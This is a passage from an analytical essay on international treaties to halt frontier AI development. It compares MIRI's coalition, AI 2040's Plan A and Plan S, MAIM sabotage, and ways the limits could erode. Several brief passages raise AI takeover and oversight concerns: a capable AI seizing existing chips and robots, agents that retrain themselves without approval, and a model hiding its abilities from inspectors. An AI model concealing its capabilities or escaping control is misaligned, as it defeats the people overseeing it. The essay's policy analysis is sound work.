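The import ban is mainly useful for maintaining political support for the halt. MIRI expects firms outside the treaty to undercut members' firms by spending less on safety, and members' firms would then lobby against the halt. But a ban on AI services wouldn't cover ordinary goods, such as cheap cars that the rival's agents had designed. The ban also does little to deny the rival a military advantage, because a poorer rival can still use a new cyberweapon.

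MIRI's own historical examples are mixed. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and most of the world responded with severe sanctions. North Korea became poorer but kept its weapons. Other states have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests that sabotage can buy time if states are willing to keep doing it.

The plan is much weaker if China is the rival. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will look for ways around existing bottlenecks in the chip supply. In AI Futures Project's online discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers in China had built a prototype of the most advanced type of chip-printing machine by 2025. The prototype hadn't yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. An American halt that relied on a chip embargo might therefore have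 only a few years before China could make its own chips, and China already has many chips.

### Two depths of halt

A halt can also limit a rival's lead by letting members keep improving their own AI. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, says people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Plan A, its main proposal, the US and China keep training better models in data centres that both can inspect. They cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The members' own AI would therefore stay close to the best in the world.

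A government would gain little by running a secret project in breach of such a deal. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to get a decisive strategic advantage.

One reader asked why a secret project would need over ten years to do about one year of work. The reply was that the project would be very short of chips. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research. Cotra's simple model gives a similar answer. With 1/200 of the computing and the same research labour, the project would find better algorithms at √(1/200), or about 7 per cent, of the normal speed, so one year of work would take about 14 years.

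Plan A would give the secret project some help, because companies would have to publish their methods. To limit this help, the plan would get most progress from larger numbers of chips, which the secret project doesn't have.

Plan S freezes progress instead. A reader suggested a stricter version, in which governments would also destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. A member of the *AI 2040* team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but conceded that a secret project with 100,000 chips might give its owner a significant advantage under Plan S, though not under Plan A. By 2040 the project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as in 2030 and be a few years from automating AI research. The team member didn't think it was obvious which way this would go.

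A deeper halt leaves a larger gap in general AI for the permitted tools to make up. Suppose a secret project gains 3 points a year on Epoch AI's index. After ten years, it would be 30 points ahead of a coalition that had frozen its models, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. It would have no lead over a coalition that had also gained 3 points a year.

However, the reader who wanted to destroy the factories replied, reasonably, that most of the hidden chips would probably fail within about five years and the project couldn't replace them. Even if the project built a very capable AI, it would have few chips to run copies on and few robots for them to direct. Building more would take years and be easy to see. Under Plan A, the same AI could try to take over part of an enormous existing stock of chips and robots. Destroying hardware could therefore widen the gap between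 models, but it would also make that gap harder to exploit.

Plan A also makes a breakdown more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an uncontrolled burst of automated AI research would be once the world had more chips. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes such a burst about five times as fast. In the scenario, computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033, which would make the burst about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and another hundredfold by 2040, which would make it about 600 times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The halting states would start almost level with the rival, but they might have no time to react if it pulled ahead.

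### Sabotage instead of parity

Halting states might not need to match a rival's AI if they could reliably disable it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this idea in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly corrupt a training run, cut off a data centre's electricity or, as a last resort, bomb it. Each state knows the others would do this, so none of them makes such a bid.

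MAIM looks well suited to a halt because a state can sabotage a rival's project without having an equally good model. The saboteur needs spies who can find the project and some means of damaging it, and data centres are large, fragile and dependent on a lot of power. A halting state would also have less to fear from retaliation in kind, since it would have no frontier project for the rival to sabotage.

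But sabotage may only delay the rival. Suppose the halting states detect each major training run 70 per cent of the time, and ruin 60 per cent of the runs they detect. They would then stop 42 per cent of all runs, and the rival would need about 1.7 attempts on average for each success. The chance of stopping five runs in a row would be about 1.3 per cent. MAIM could still work as a deterrent if the rival thought that trying again would bring much worse attacks.

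The main objection is that states might not act in time, or at all. Forethought makes it against Plan A, which includes a close relative of MAIM called mutually assured compute destruction. Under Plan A, the US would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without bombing its homeland. The chips would also stop working without regular "continue" messages from the other side. Forethought sees three difficulties:

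- Governments might take days to detect a violation, by which time the cheat's AI could already be far ahead.
- The cheat might defend its data centres or disable the switches in its chips.
- The injured government might decide that punishment would cost it too much.

Forethought worries most about the third. Fear of retaliation stops states from attacking first with nuclear weapons, but in Plan A it could stop a state from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy that state's data centres in return. If the US cheated and China responded as the plan requires, China would go from having about half as much computing as the US to about a tenth. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, though few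 governments would be comfortable with that after the accidents of 2026.

A halting state would have less to lose economically than a member of Plan A, but would otherwise be in a worse position. A rival that had never joined wouldn't have put its data centres in Mongolia, so the halting state would have to attack them on the rival's territory. If the rival had nuclear weapons, they would deter attacks on its data centres as well as its cities. Covert sabotage would be safer, but would become harder as the rival's newer agents improved its computer security. MAIM is therefore most useful early in a halt, when the rival's lead is small, but leaders will also find an attack hardest to justify then.

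MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful people want the wealth and power of superintelligence so badly that no threat would deter them. It therefore compares its treaty to a wartime alliance, which aims to defeat an enemy rather than deter one. Its examples include Athens allying with Sparta against Persia, and the Western powers with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. But Persia and Germany had invaded or attacked most of the countries that fought them. A rival that was only training a better model would give a divided coalition much less reason to act.

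### When the limits start to slip

If the rival pulled ahead and sabotage seemed too dangerous, many officials would want to allow more AI at home. The treaties would have to say who could permit this. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project plan explains in detail how governments would watch and destroy each other's computing but has no actual decision procedures.

MIRI's draft would let the coalition's technical body change the limits on training, data centres and research immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. MIRI wants this power partly so that the coalition can respond to progress outside it, presumably by tightening the limits as algorithms improve. But an official could equally argue for loosening the limits, on the grounds that they endangered security by letting a rival get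 ahead. The council would begin with only two members, the US and China, and if both feared the rival, neither would object. Three tenfold increases would raise MIRI's limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^27, the ceiling in Keep the Future Human.

Leaving the treaty would be much harder than loosening it. A departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its own large data centres, and the coalition could still attack any project it started afterwards. So a frightened government would probably stay in and ask for exceptions.

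Each exception could be quite sensible. Suppose the halt lets hospitals use pre-halt agents to repair their software, and a rival's agents keep breaking in:

1. The old agents don't recognise the new attacks, so the coalition lets defenders retrain them more heavily.
2. The attackers begin to combine software flaws with fake phone calls, so the agents get access to staff emails and learn how people behave.
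3. The attacks change every day, so the coalition lets the agents retrain themselves without waiting for approval.

The hospitals now have general agents that improve themselves, which is very close to what the halt was meant to prevent. If OpenAI is right that general systems are replacing specialised ones, the best available "tool" for a job will also increasingly be a general model with a narrow label. Companies would lobby for looser limits too. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips.

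Limits can also slip without anyone deciding to change them. The reader who wanted to destroy chip factories imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI more pleasant to use. The Indian regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model also seems slightly smarter, though standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has only 200 staff, and before it can resolve the matter with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small change. The reader thinks that policing algorithms like this could slow progress at most twofold, and that companies willing to skirt the rules would come out ahead.

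Some rules would make the limits less likely to slip. The technical body could keep its power to tighten limits immediately, while loosening them would require a council vote and several months' notice. Emergency permissions could expire automatically, after which their holders would have to delete the models they had adapted. Limits could also apply to a model's whole history, because if MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP on retraining applied to each round separately, ten rounds could total 10^24 FLOP.

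Inspectors could test what else a system had learned. A narrow detector should be useless at chemistry, and a retrained pre-halt model should be no better at AI research than before. Such tests would catch large changes more reliably than small ones, and a model might hide what it could do. Limits on chips are easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but the count doesn't show what an agent is doing.

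All these rules would slow the halting states' response to a real threat. Several months' notice is no use against a model that can turn a patch into an attack within hours. The coalition could agree in advance which tools would become legal if a rival showed a particular ability. If a rival's agents could take over the control systems of power stations, for instance, grid operators might get permission to retrain their defensive agents for 90 days on a fixed number of chips. Officials could write and test such permissions while they were still calm, but they would have to guess which abilities the rival would develop.
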